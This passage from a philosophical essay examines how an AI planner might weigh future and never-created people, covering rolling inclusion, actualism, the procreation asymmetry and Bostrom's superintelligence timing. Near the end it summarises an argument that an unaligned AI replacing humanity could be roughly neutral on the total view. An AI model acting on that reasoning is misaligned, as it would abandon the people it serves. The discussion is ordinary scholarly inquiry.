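However, A-efficiency protects more later people than rolling inclusion does. When the family in the small flat compares moving with staying, an A-comparison includes the baby due in December, who will exist either way, but not the third child. An AI under rolling inclusion leaves out both until they are born. A-efficiency still gives no direct protection to people like the third child, whose existence depends on the choice.

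### Children born for a parent's sake

Existing people may still create new people even when possible people get no weight of their own. Golosov and colleagues describe a parent who has 100 units and must spend 24 to raise each child, in addition to what the child consumes. The parent's utility is the square root of the parent's own consumption plus the square root of each child's consumption.

| Children | Parent consumes | Each child consumes | Parent's utility |
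|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | none | 10.0 |
| One | 38 | 38 | 12.3 |
| Two | 17.3 | 17.3 | 12.5 |

An AI that served only this parent would recommend two children, though it gave neither any weight. It would recommend them only because the parent wanted them, so if the parent cared less about children, or the cost of raising one rose enough, it would recommend none.

One child with 38 units is also an A-efficient outcome. To have a second child without taking anything from the first, the parent would have to split the remaining 14 units with the second, leaving each with 7 and lowering the parent's utility to 11.5. So guaranteeing the first child's share can prevent the birth of a second, much as giving the first newcomers full weight kept the larger population at 141.

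Sometimes the danger is that parents will create children who are badly off. Pérez-Nievas (2023), in *Efficiency with endogenous population growth. Do children have too many rights?*, objects that an added person's living conditions don't affect an A-comparison unless other people care about them. In a variation on the last example, raising a child takes only 5 units and the first child is guaranteed 60. With one child, the parent has 35 units and a utility of about 13.7. With two, the parent can take 15 units, give the second child 15 and reach a utility of about 15.5. The parent gains and the first child loses nothing, so having the second child counts as better under the A-comparison, even though that child gets a quarter of what the first one has.

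Pérez-Nievas also reports that if parents value children only as a kind of consumption, the only efficient outcome is for the first generation to take all its children's income. The children consume nothing, and no more are born.

He prefers a version of P-efficiency with a stricter standard for adding people. A new person must be at least as well off as the members of the same generation who are already alive. Otherwise, adding that person makes society worse off, even if everyone else gains. Under this standard, the parent's own gain in the variation would not justify a second child with 15 units.

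Rolling inclusion would help this second child in another way. Once the child is born, an AI that gives all three people equal weight will give each of them 30 of the remaining 90 units. This corrects a bias that existed before birth, but only in how much a child receives, and only for a child somebody already wanted to create. A parent who expects equal division may also decide not to have the second child, to protect the first child's 60 units.

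### Plans that the next group rejects

The founders who want 188 people but stop at 141 have the same kind of time inconsistency that led Wei Dai to expect an AI to close its list of principals. If they had already built homes for 188 people, 47 places would stay empty.

Other rules avoid this problem, as the example shows:

| Rule | Population if the AI adds people all at once | Population if it adds them one at a time |
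|---|---|---|
| Everyone has full weight, before and after birth | 250 | 250 |
| Founders have full weight, and everyone else 0.8 forever | 188 | 188 |
| New people have a weight of 0.8 before birth and full weight afterwards | 188 | 141 |

An AI using the second rule sticks to its plan by permanently giving newcomers less weight. If it could choose people's shares as well as their number, it would create about 94 people and give each 4 units, while each founder kept 6.25. So in this example, an AI cannot give people less weight before birth, give them equal weight afterwards and also stick to its plan.

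Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist demographic norms and parenting rights*, studied consistency more generally using decision trees, which set out a series of choices and chance events. In some trees, the choices affect who exists. Norms for these choices are dynamically consistent if following the original plan remains right at every later stage. Hammond concluded that consistent norms lead to classical utilitarianism, given a form of ethical liberalism, the ethical irrelevance of distant ancestors and a weak continuity condition.

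Those further conditions matter because the rule that permanently favours the founders is also consistent. A preference for fewer people isn't inconsistent in itself, and the problem comes from a weight that changes at birth. Golosov and colleagues discuss critical-level utilitarianism, on which a new life improves the world only if its well-being exceeds a set level. If that level were about 0.15 in the example, an AI would stop at 188 however many steps it took, and would treat everyone alike.

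Classical utilitarianism can favour a huge population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller one whose lives are very good, which philosophers call the repugnant conclusion. Hammond thought the best way to avoid it was to recognise that potential parents have legitimate interests in the size of their families. Those interests plausibly limit what an AI may ask of parents. But they belong to people who already exist, so giving them more weight would not help anyone whom parents decide not to create.

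A deeper disagreement is over whether outcomes have a single correct ranking. In *The Welfare Economics of Population*, Broome (1996) looks for a single betterness relation between whole histories of the world. He holds that logic requires this relation to be transitive, so if one history is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must be better than the third.

Two-stage theories, which use one set of weights before birth and another afterwards, do not give such a ranking. The 100 founders rank a population of 188 above one of 141, but when 141 people exist, those people rank 141 above 188. Both rankings follow from the same theory, but they can't both be right about which history is better.

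A-comparisons fail Broome's requirement more directly, since they can go round in a circle. For example, three plans might each lead to two births:

- The first plan produces Ida, with a well-being of 2, and Jon, with 1.
- The second produces Jon, with 2, and Kit, with 1.
- The third produces Kit, with 2, and Ida, with 1.

If the plans affect nobody else, the second beats the first because Jon is better off, the third beats the second because Kit is, and the first beats the third because Ida is. Each plan is beaten by another, so none is A-efficient. Golosov and colleagues acknowledge that such circles can occur, but show that A-efficient outcomes exist in all but exceptional cases.

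Dasgupta accepts that his theory gives no single ranking but denies that this makes it incoherent. In *Birth and Death*, he replies that the charge holds only if we try to evaluate outcomes "from nowhere", whereas on his theory people always judge from the situation they are in. He had argued similarly in *Lives and well-being* (1988) that non-existence is not a state and that we should not expect one overall ethical ranking when people can choose how many others will exist.

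This reply is convincing for a family. Parents who once wanted four children may stop at two without making a mistake, because they now have two children to consider. It is less convincing for an AI that plans over many generations, because its plan will involve people with different standpoints and it needs a way to choose between those standpoints. If it always uses the standpoint of the people who exist now, founders who foresee the conflict will have a reason to fix the number of people before anyone else is created.

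### Weighting people by the chance that they will live

Three decades after his first paper, Hammond defended a different way to be consistent. In *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020) propose maximising expected total utility, with each generation's utility multiplied by the probability that humanity survives long enough for that generation to live.

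They contrast this with discounting people merely for living later. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a life that begins in 35 years counts half as much as an identical life that begins now. Under their proposal, if the risk of extinction were 0.1% a year, the later life would count about 97% as much. It would count less only because it might never begin.

This discount does not create the founders' problem. With the same 0.1% risk, generations 50 and 100 years away have weights of about 0.95 and 0.90. If humanity survives the first 50 years, the weights become 1 and 0.95. The nearer generation counts about 5% more than the later one both times, so nobody gains a reason to abandon the plan as time passes. In the 100-person example, where survival is certain, the AI would aim for 250 people at every step.

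Chichilnisky and colleagues justify the weights by imagining someone who must choose for society without knowing which person they will be. The chooser has the same chance of being each person, on condition that the person's generation survives to exist. They claim that the resulting goal is coherent and consistent over time, even when policy can affect the size of each generation. They give three conditions that together make the sum well defined:

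1. There are upper and lower limits to how good or bad a life can be.
2. Everyone who never exists has the same utility, which they set at zero.
3. The risk of extinction is high enough, and population growth slow enough, for the expected number of people who will ever live to be finite and to stay below a fixed limit.

The third condition excludes some ordinary-looking forecasts. If the population grew by 0.5% a year forever and the annual risk of extinction stayed at 0.1%, the expected number of future people would be infinite and the sum would give no answer.

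They also assume that people have a negligible effect on the background risk from events such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. That is reasonable for a supervolcano but much less so for dangers people create. Chichilnisky and colleagues say in their introduction that badly managed climate change could make human extinction more likely. An AI that could change the risk would need to treat survival as a result of its choices instead of taking the probabilities as given.

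The second condition, which sets the utility of non-existence at zero, matters most for the number of people created. Under it, creating someone whose utility is above zero adds to the total, just as improving an existing person's life by the same amount does. This is why 62 possible people can outweigh the 58 units everyone else would lose from their arrival. Someone who thinks a person loses nothing by never existing can accept the survival probabilities and still reject that trade.

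## Whether people who are never created have been neglected

If the family in the small flat decides to stay, the third child will never be born and will never have any weight under rolling inclusion. Premise 5 is that everyone the AI neglected eventually arrives. So either the third child is a counterexample, or leaving that child out was not neglect. Philosophers have defended both views.

### Nobody goes without

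Jan Narveson argued in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967) that utilitarians have no duty to create happy people. He later summed up this view as being in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people.

If the parents ignore their daughter, she is worse off than she could have been, but if they never have a third child, nobody is worse off for not having been born, because that child never exists. On Narveson's view, happiness matters because it is good for the people who have it. To see whom a birth would benefit, we should therefore look at people who will exist anyway, such as the daughter, who might like another sibling.

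This fits the way people usually judge one another. They may blame a couple for neglecting a child, but hardly anyone blames a couple for not having one. The view still requires an AI to consider everyone who will exist whatever it decides, including the baby due in December. Narveson also thought it wrong to have a child who was sure to be miserable, because that child would exist and suffer. Together, these claims form what philosophers call the procreation asymmetry, the view that there is a reason against creating a miserable life but no matching reason to create a happy one.

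David Heyd goes further in *Genethics* (1992). He holds that value is always value for someone, so nobody can judge a world better or worse without reference to the people who live in it. On his view, a decision about creating people should consider only the interests of those who will exist whatever is decided. The parents may consider their own wishes, their daughter's and the baby's, but the third child has no interests that could count for or against the decision. If Heyd is right, an AI that ignores possible people has no bias to correct, and they don't threaten premise 5.

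Heyd's view also implies that a child who is certain to live in agony has no claim against being created. The parents do wrong only if the birth harms someone else, perhaps the daughter or the people who must pay for the child's care. Heyd accepts this, but it is much harder to believe than the claim that the parents may stop at two.

### A loss that nobody suffers

On the total view, the third child is a counterexample to premise 5, because the absence of a good life makes the world worse even if nobody is worse off.

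The daughter's life contains friendships, jokes and afternoons at the swimming pool, and most people would say it is good that these things happen. If her life adds something good to the world, a world without her would lack it, whether or not anyone noticed. A defender of the total view can also ask why happiness should count for nothing in deciding whether to create someone when misery counts for so much.

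People who are never created could be by far the largest group an AI neglects. Suppose 100 million people would be born every year for the next million years if humanity survives. That is 100 trillion people, about 12,000 times as many as are alive today.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom considered the still larger numbers of people who could live if humanity settled other stars. He argued that utilitarians should care more about safety than speed, even though each year of delay means that some people who could have lived never will. Suppose a civilisation would flourish equally in every year of the next billion. Starting 10 million years late would lose 1% of that time, and raising its chance of ever starting by one percentage point would gain as much. Even a very long delay can therefore be worthwhile if it makes extinction slightly less likely. Bostrom reduced the utilitarian's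 task to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!", where an existential risk is one that threatens to destroy humanity or its long-term potential.

The total view can require existing people to give up a lot. In the example of the 100 founders, it implied that adding people was better even though everyone already alive would have less. Someone can reject that requirement and still think that a future with 100 trillion good lives would be better than an empty one. Holding both opinions while remaining neutral about each extra person is difficult, and John Broome has argued that nobody can do so consistently.

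### Three outcomes for one child

Broome's argument in *Weighing Lives* (2004) requires only three outcomes. Suppose the family's third child, if born, will have asthma that a doctor can treat after birth at no cost to the family. The child will be the same person with or without treatment, so the nonidentity problem does not arise.

| Outcome | Well-being of each of the other four | Well-being of the third child |
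|---|---|---|
| No third child | 70 | does not exist |
| Third child, no treatment | 70 | 50 |
| Third child, treatment | 70 | 80 |

If adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, the second and third outcomes each seem exactly as good as the first, and are therefore as good as each other. But treatment makes the child 30 units better off and harms nobody, so the third outcome is better than the second.

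A defender of neutrality can answer that "neutral" may mean "not comparable" rather than "equally good". An outcome with an extra person may be neither better nor worse than one without, yet not equally good either, as can happen with two very different careers. This avoids the contradiction, but Broome has a further argument.

Suppose paying for the child's treatment lowers each of the other four people from 70 to 65. Once the child exists, treatment is still worth it, because the child gains 30 units and the others lose 20 in total. If having the child and paying for treatment were worse than having no third child, having the child without treatment would be worse still. But neutrality rules that out, because the other four stay at 70 if the child is untreated. So having the child and paying for treatment cannot be worse than having no third child, even though four people lose 5 units each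 and the only thing to offset their loss is a supposedly neutral addition. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy, because it swallows up the harm to the other four.

Greedy neutrality would be dangerous in an AI, because the AI could make its principals worse off, create some people at the same time, and correctly report that the result was not worse. Broome concludes that adding a person is neutral at only one level of well-being, although where that level lies may be vague. Adding someone above that level makes the world better, so an AI that gives such people no weight leaves out something that matters.

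Narveson and Heyd can resist the argument by refusing to rank whole outcomes, as Dasgupta did. They would say that the parents owe treatment to a child who exists but nothing to one who doesn't, and that there is no further question about which world is best. This reply works better for parents than for an AI that has to compare national plans with different populations.

### Counting everyone who will ever exist

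Moral actualism lies between Heyd's view and the total view, and it resembles rolling inclusion more closely than either does. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025), in *The Parent Trap*, define it as the view that an act is permissible if and only if no alternative would have been better for actual people. Actual people are everyone who ever lives in the world as it turns out, including people born centuries from now. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, traces this restriction to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who wanted to avoid talk of people who might have existed but never will.

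Under both actualism and rolling inclusion, the same people eventually get full weight, and people who are never created get none. The two views differ on when a person starts to count. An actualist in 2030 already counts a child who will be born in 2060, while an AI under rolling inclusion does not count that child until 2060.

There is a respectable reason for drawing the line where actualism does. Griffith defends the rights of future people by appealing to eternalism, the theory that past, present and future things are equally real. On this theory, someone born in 2060 is distant from us in time, much as someone in Australia may be distant in space, but is no less real. A third child who is never born exists at no time, so this defense does not extend to that child.

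But actualism is odd in that who is actual depends on what people choose. Suppose the other four family members each have a well-being of 70 if the family stays and 65 if it moves, and the third child would have 60 in the house. Someone who does not exist counts as zero.

| What the family does | Who counts | Total if it stays | Total if it moves | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | Four people | 280 | 260 | Staying was right |
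| Moves | Five people | 280 | 320 | Moving was right |

An actualist AI cannot tell the parents which option is right until it knows which one they will take. Broome thought this was enough to cast serious doubt on the theory. Spencer, in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, accepts that what people ought to do can depend on what they actually do. On his view, the parents will have acted rightly whichever option they choose, and if they move, they were obliged to create the child. Nobody can violate such an obligation, because it exists only when people fulfil it.

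This is less reassuring when the planner is an AI, because it could correctly defend either choice afterward as the best one for everyone who turned out to exist. Someone auditing the decision by actualist standards would find nothing wrong in either case.

### Damned either way

Caspar Hare described a worse case in *Voices from Another World* (2007), and Bax explains it in *What is Moral Actualism?* (2023). Kate has to create either Jack or Jane, each of whom would be relentlessly miserable and would rather not exist. If she creates Jack, only his misery counts, because he is actual and Jane is not, so Kate ought to have created Jane. If she creates Jane, the same reasoning implies that she ought to have created Jack.

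Kate knows this before she decides. Hare, quoted by Spencer, describes someone in her position as "weakly fated to do what you ought not to do". The verdict is the same even if one life would be much worse than the other. If Jack's well-being would be −10 and Jane's −20, and Kate creates Jack, actualism still implies that she should have created Jane.

Defenders have several replies. Daniel Cohen keeps the theory but adds that wrongness comes in degrees. On his view, Kate should create Jack because that would be less wrong than creating Jane. Campbell and Kaczmarek remain uneasy because Kate would follow this advice knowing that the other option was the permissible one.

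Hare also considers a variant that judges each option by the people who would exist if Kate took it. Under this variant, it is wrong, whatever she actually does, to create a miserable person when she could create nobody. However, the variant also makes both options wrong in the choice between Jack and Jane.

Spencer instead amends actualism, arguing that a fact can make an act permissible only if it would still hold when the agent performed the act. He compares this to belief. A person's record might suggest that she would make a good politician, but if believing so is strong evidence that she would make a bad one, her record does not entitle her to believe it. Similarly, Jane's absence cannot make it permissible for Kate to create her, because creating Jane would end that absence.

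On Spencer's theory, the best options are those that do best both for people who are actual and for people who would be actual if the agent chose those options. Neither creating Jack nor creating Jane passes this test. Spencer offers two ways to finish the theory. Under one, Kate faces a dilemma in which every option is wrong. Under the other, she should minimise regret, meaning how much better she could have done for the people she ends up with. Creating Jack has a regret of 10 and creating Jane a regret of 20, so she should create Jack.

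Bax's reply is the most relevant here because it comes close to making rolling inclusion a moral theory. She argues that "actual" should mean existing now. On this definition, neither Jack nor Jane has interests that count when Kate decides, because neither exists then, and actualism no longer contradicts itself. In her view, people acquire a right to have their interests considered when they are born. She compares this with fidelity, since someone who expects to meet a future partner owes that partner no loyalty before they meet.

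If Bax is right, rolling inclusion has no bias to correct, because it gives people weight exactly when they gain moral weight. But the child in Parfit's wood is cut by the glass, whereas a future partner usually loses nothing through our earlier relationships. Bax also points out that we do not know who future people will be or what they will want, but we can know that a child will not want to step on glass without knowing who the child is. Bax allows that present people may protect the future because they care about it or accept a general moral standard. An AI would then protect later people only as far as its principals happened to care about them or accept such a standard.

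### The parent trap

Many actualists hope their theory will explain the procreation asymmetry. No actual person has lost anything if parents do not create a happy child, whereas a miserable child they do create is an actual person who has lost something.

Campbell and Kaczmarek think that this explanation fails, and their example also shows what rolling inclusion would do. Wilma has a genetic disease that would make any child of hers miserable. She would like a child even so. A cure exists, but it is painful and expensive, and she would have to take it before conceiving. Her options, with the well-being levels from their calculation, are these:

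| Wilma's choice | Wilma | Her child, Pebbles |
|---|---|---|
| Have no child | 10 | does not exist |
| Have Pebbles without the cure | 12 | −1 |
| Take the cure and have Pebbles | 2 | 10 |

If Wilma has no child, she is the only actual person in the example. She would have been better off with an untreated Pebbles, so actualism implies that she acted wrongly. Having Pebbles without the cure is also wrong, because the combined well-being of Wilma and Pebbles would have been higher with it. Only having Pebbles and curing her is permissible. Wilma must therefore have a child at great personal sacrifice, merely because she could also have had one and left her uncured. Hare's variant and both versions of Spencer's theory have the same implication.

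This is a serious problem for anyone who believes the asymmetry. If Wilma has no duty to create a happy child when she loses nothing by doing so, she can hardly have one when she would lose 8 units. Campbell and Kaczmarek tried two further repairs that let Wilma remain childless, but both also permit creating a person with a hellish life for a slight benefit to the parent.

Melinda Roberts (2018), in *Modal Ethics*, uses a similar case to argue more broadly that merely possible people have moral status. In one option, A lives alone at 10. In another, A has 11 and B has 1. In the third, both have 5. Judged only by A's interests, leaving A alone at 10 is wrong, since A could have had 11. But A could have had 11 only if B got 1 instead of 5. Anyone who thinks this excuses leaving A alone is giving weight to B, who then never exists. This does not imply that B has a claim to be created, since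 B may only have a claim against being created and then left at 1.

### Promises nobody has to make

Johann Frick explains the asymmetry differently. He defends it in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014), and in *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (2020) he compares having a child with making a promise.

Frick thinks our reasons to care about a person's well-being are conditional, like our reasons to keep promises. If you promise to help a friend move house, you have a reason to turn up, but you have no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. You can avoid breaking promises either by keeping the ones you make or by making none. Similarly, on his view, if we create someone, we should see that their life goes well. Parents can meet this requirement by having a happy child or by having no child. Parents who knowingly have a miserable child violate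 it, just as someone who makes a promise they know they cannot keep does wrong in making it.

The comparison explains why the two halves of the asymmetry belong together, and it allows Wilma to stay childless, but it leaves a difficulty about risk. Suppose an AI is planning a town where 1,000 children will be born. It expects 990 of them to have a well-being of 50 and ten to have illnesses so painful that their well-being is −20. If happy lives provide no reason to create people and miserable ones provide a reason against it, the AI must count 200 units of misery against the town and none of the children's happiness in its favor. The AI should then not build the town unless existing people want it enough. The same reasoning would count against almost any large group of births. Frick's defender needs the good lives to justify the risk without creating a duty to bring people into existence,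 and it isn't obvious how they could.

People may also find the asymmetry less obvious than philosophers suppose. Campbell and Kaczmarek mention an experiment by Dean Spears (2020), in which most participants reported intuitions that conflicted with it. Jonas Aaron replied that the experiment did not test the asymmetry properly.

### Created to suffer

Accepting Narveson's slogan is not enough to defend premise 5. The slogan implies that the happy people an AI never creates have lost nothing, and everyone else is created. But some of the people created will be miserable, and being created harms them.

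Suppose Wilma asks an AI that follows rolling inclusion for advice. Only Wilma counts before Pebbles exists, so the AI compares 10, 12 and 2 and recommends having Pebbles without the cure. When Pebbles is born, she becomes a principal with the same weight as her mother, and the AI does its best for both of them. It can pay for painkillers and good nursing, but it is too late for the cure, which Wilma had to take before conceiving.

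Admission corrects less in Pebbles's case than in any earlier example. A child who gets the small bedroom can swap later, and newcomers can at least rebuild a town. But if Pebbles's illness is incurable, her equal vote can reduce her suffering but cannot make her life worth living. Ending her life would not put her in the position of someone who had never lived either, because she would already have suffered.

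Wilma might refuse the advice because she cares about the child she would have. An AI that serves her would then recommend something else, but only because of her concern. A company that creates digital minds might have no such concern. Suppose it wants to run a test that puts each new mind in agony, and the AI stops each test after an hour because the mind now counts. The next mind does not exist yet, so its agony has no weight of its own in the decision to start again. If the company creates 10,000 minds one after another, they will suffer for more than a year in total, even though the AI gave each one equal weight from the moment it existed.

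An AI can avoid this only if it considers how a person's life would go before it creates them. It need not accept the total view to do so, because it could refuse to create anyone whose life it expected to be worse than nothing and remain neutral about creating happy lives, in line with the asymmetry. But this would still give weight to someone who does not exist, which rolling inclusion does not allow.

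### Superintelligence for people alive now

Recent writing on AI often deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does this when asking when people should launch AI far more capable than any human. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day without such AI.

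In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability of failure *x*, launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or roughly whenever *x* is below 97%. The result depends heavily on the longer lives. If success added only 20 years, the same formula would give a limit of about 33%.

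Bostrom does not present 97% as an acceptable risk. His later models include continued safety research, a discount on distant benefits and people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. In many of them, it is best to reach the capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. In a note to the online forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he set aside the impersonal standpoint, which also counts people who may never exist. In the discussion of the paper, a commenter who is evidently Bostrom adds that he would not call the person-affecting standpoint correct or endorse it all things considered.

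The choice of standpoint can reverse the answer. Suppose people can either launch now, with a 50% risk of killing everyone, or wait 50 years and launch with a 10% risk. Suppose also that a trillion people would live after a successful launch, and that success would give everyone alive at the time 1,400 more years.

| Whose interests | Launch now | Wait 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with 40 years left | 700 expected years | 40 years |
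| A newborn with 80 years left | 700 expected years | 1,310 expected years |
| People born after the launch | 500 billion expected lives | 900 billion expected lives |

Suppose everyone would otherwise live to 80 and the population is spread evenly across all ages. Existing people would then get an average of 700 years from launching now and about 507 from waiting, so an AI that served them all equally would launch now. On the total view, waiting is far better because it adds 400 billion expected lives.

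If the launch goes wrong, there will be no newcomers to correct the decision. If the gamble pays off, most of the people who later review it will probably be grateful. So the launch could be judged favourably in every case where people survive to judge it.

A standard based on the interests of present people does not match every present person's interests, either. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable. The newborn in the table would do better to wait, and so might an older person who expects the launch to fail. Haggstrom, for example, writes in *Full speed ahead* at 58 that he fears an AI catastrophe will kill him before he is 65, and he calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

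Matthew Barnett compares several moral standpoints in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024). From the standpoint of people alive now or soon, he thinks alignment is clearly valuable, but delaying AI is probably bad if the risk of extinction or something similar is below about one in three. He thinks someone who cares above all about preserving the human species should accept a long delay even for a small reduction in risk.

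He argues that on the total view, aligning AI with human preferences may be roughly neutral. An AI civilisation that replaced humanity would not leave the universe empty, and its members might be conscious and happy. Most people have no strong wish to fill the universe with happy beings, so an AI that served them faithfully might never create most of the lives that the total view values. An unaligned AI might create more of them.

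In the comments, a critic objected to Barnett that a small group deliberately using its resources to create very good lives could produce more value than the rest of the economy did by accident. The critic added that people might come to care more about such lives as they reflected. Barnett replied that unaligned AIs could reflect too, and might turn out more utilitarian than humans. Neither side has evidence about what such AIs would want. Aligning AI with living people is still a separate aim from creating as much happiness as possible, and admitting whoever is born serves both aims only if those people choose to create many more people.

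The views disagree about whether an AI shows a bias when it gives possible people no weight before they exist:

| View | Is it a bias to ignore happy people who are never created? | Is it a bias to ignore the misery of people before creating them? | Does admitting people at birth correct the bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Yes | Yes | No: the happy people never arrive, and the miserable arrive too late |
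| Broome's single neutral level | Yes, if their lives would be above it | Yes | No, for the same reasons |
| Procreation asymmetry (Narveson, Frick) | No | Yes | No: the harm has begun |
| Actualism | No | Yes, if they are in fact created | Only harm that is still reversible |
| Bax's actualism | No | No | There is nothing to correct |
| Heyd | No | No, unless existing people are harmed | There is nothing to correct |
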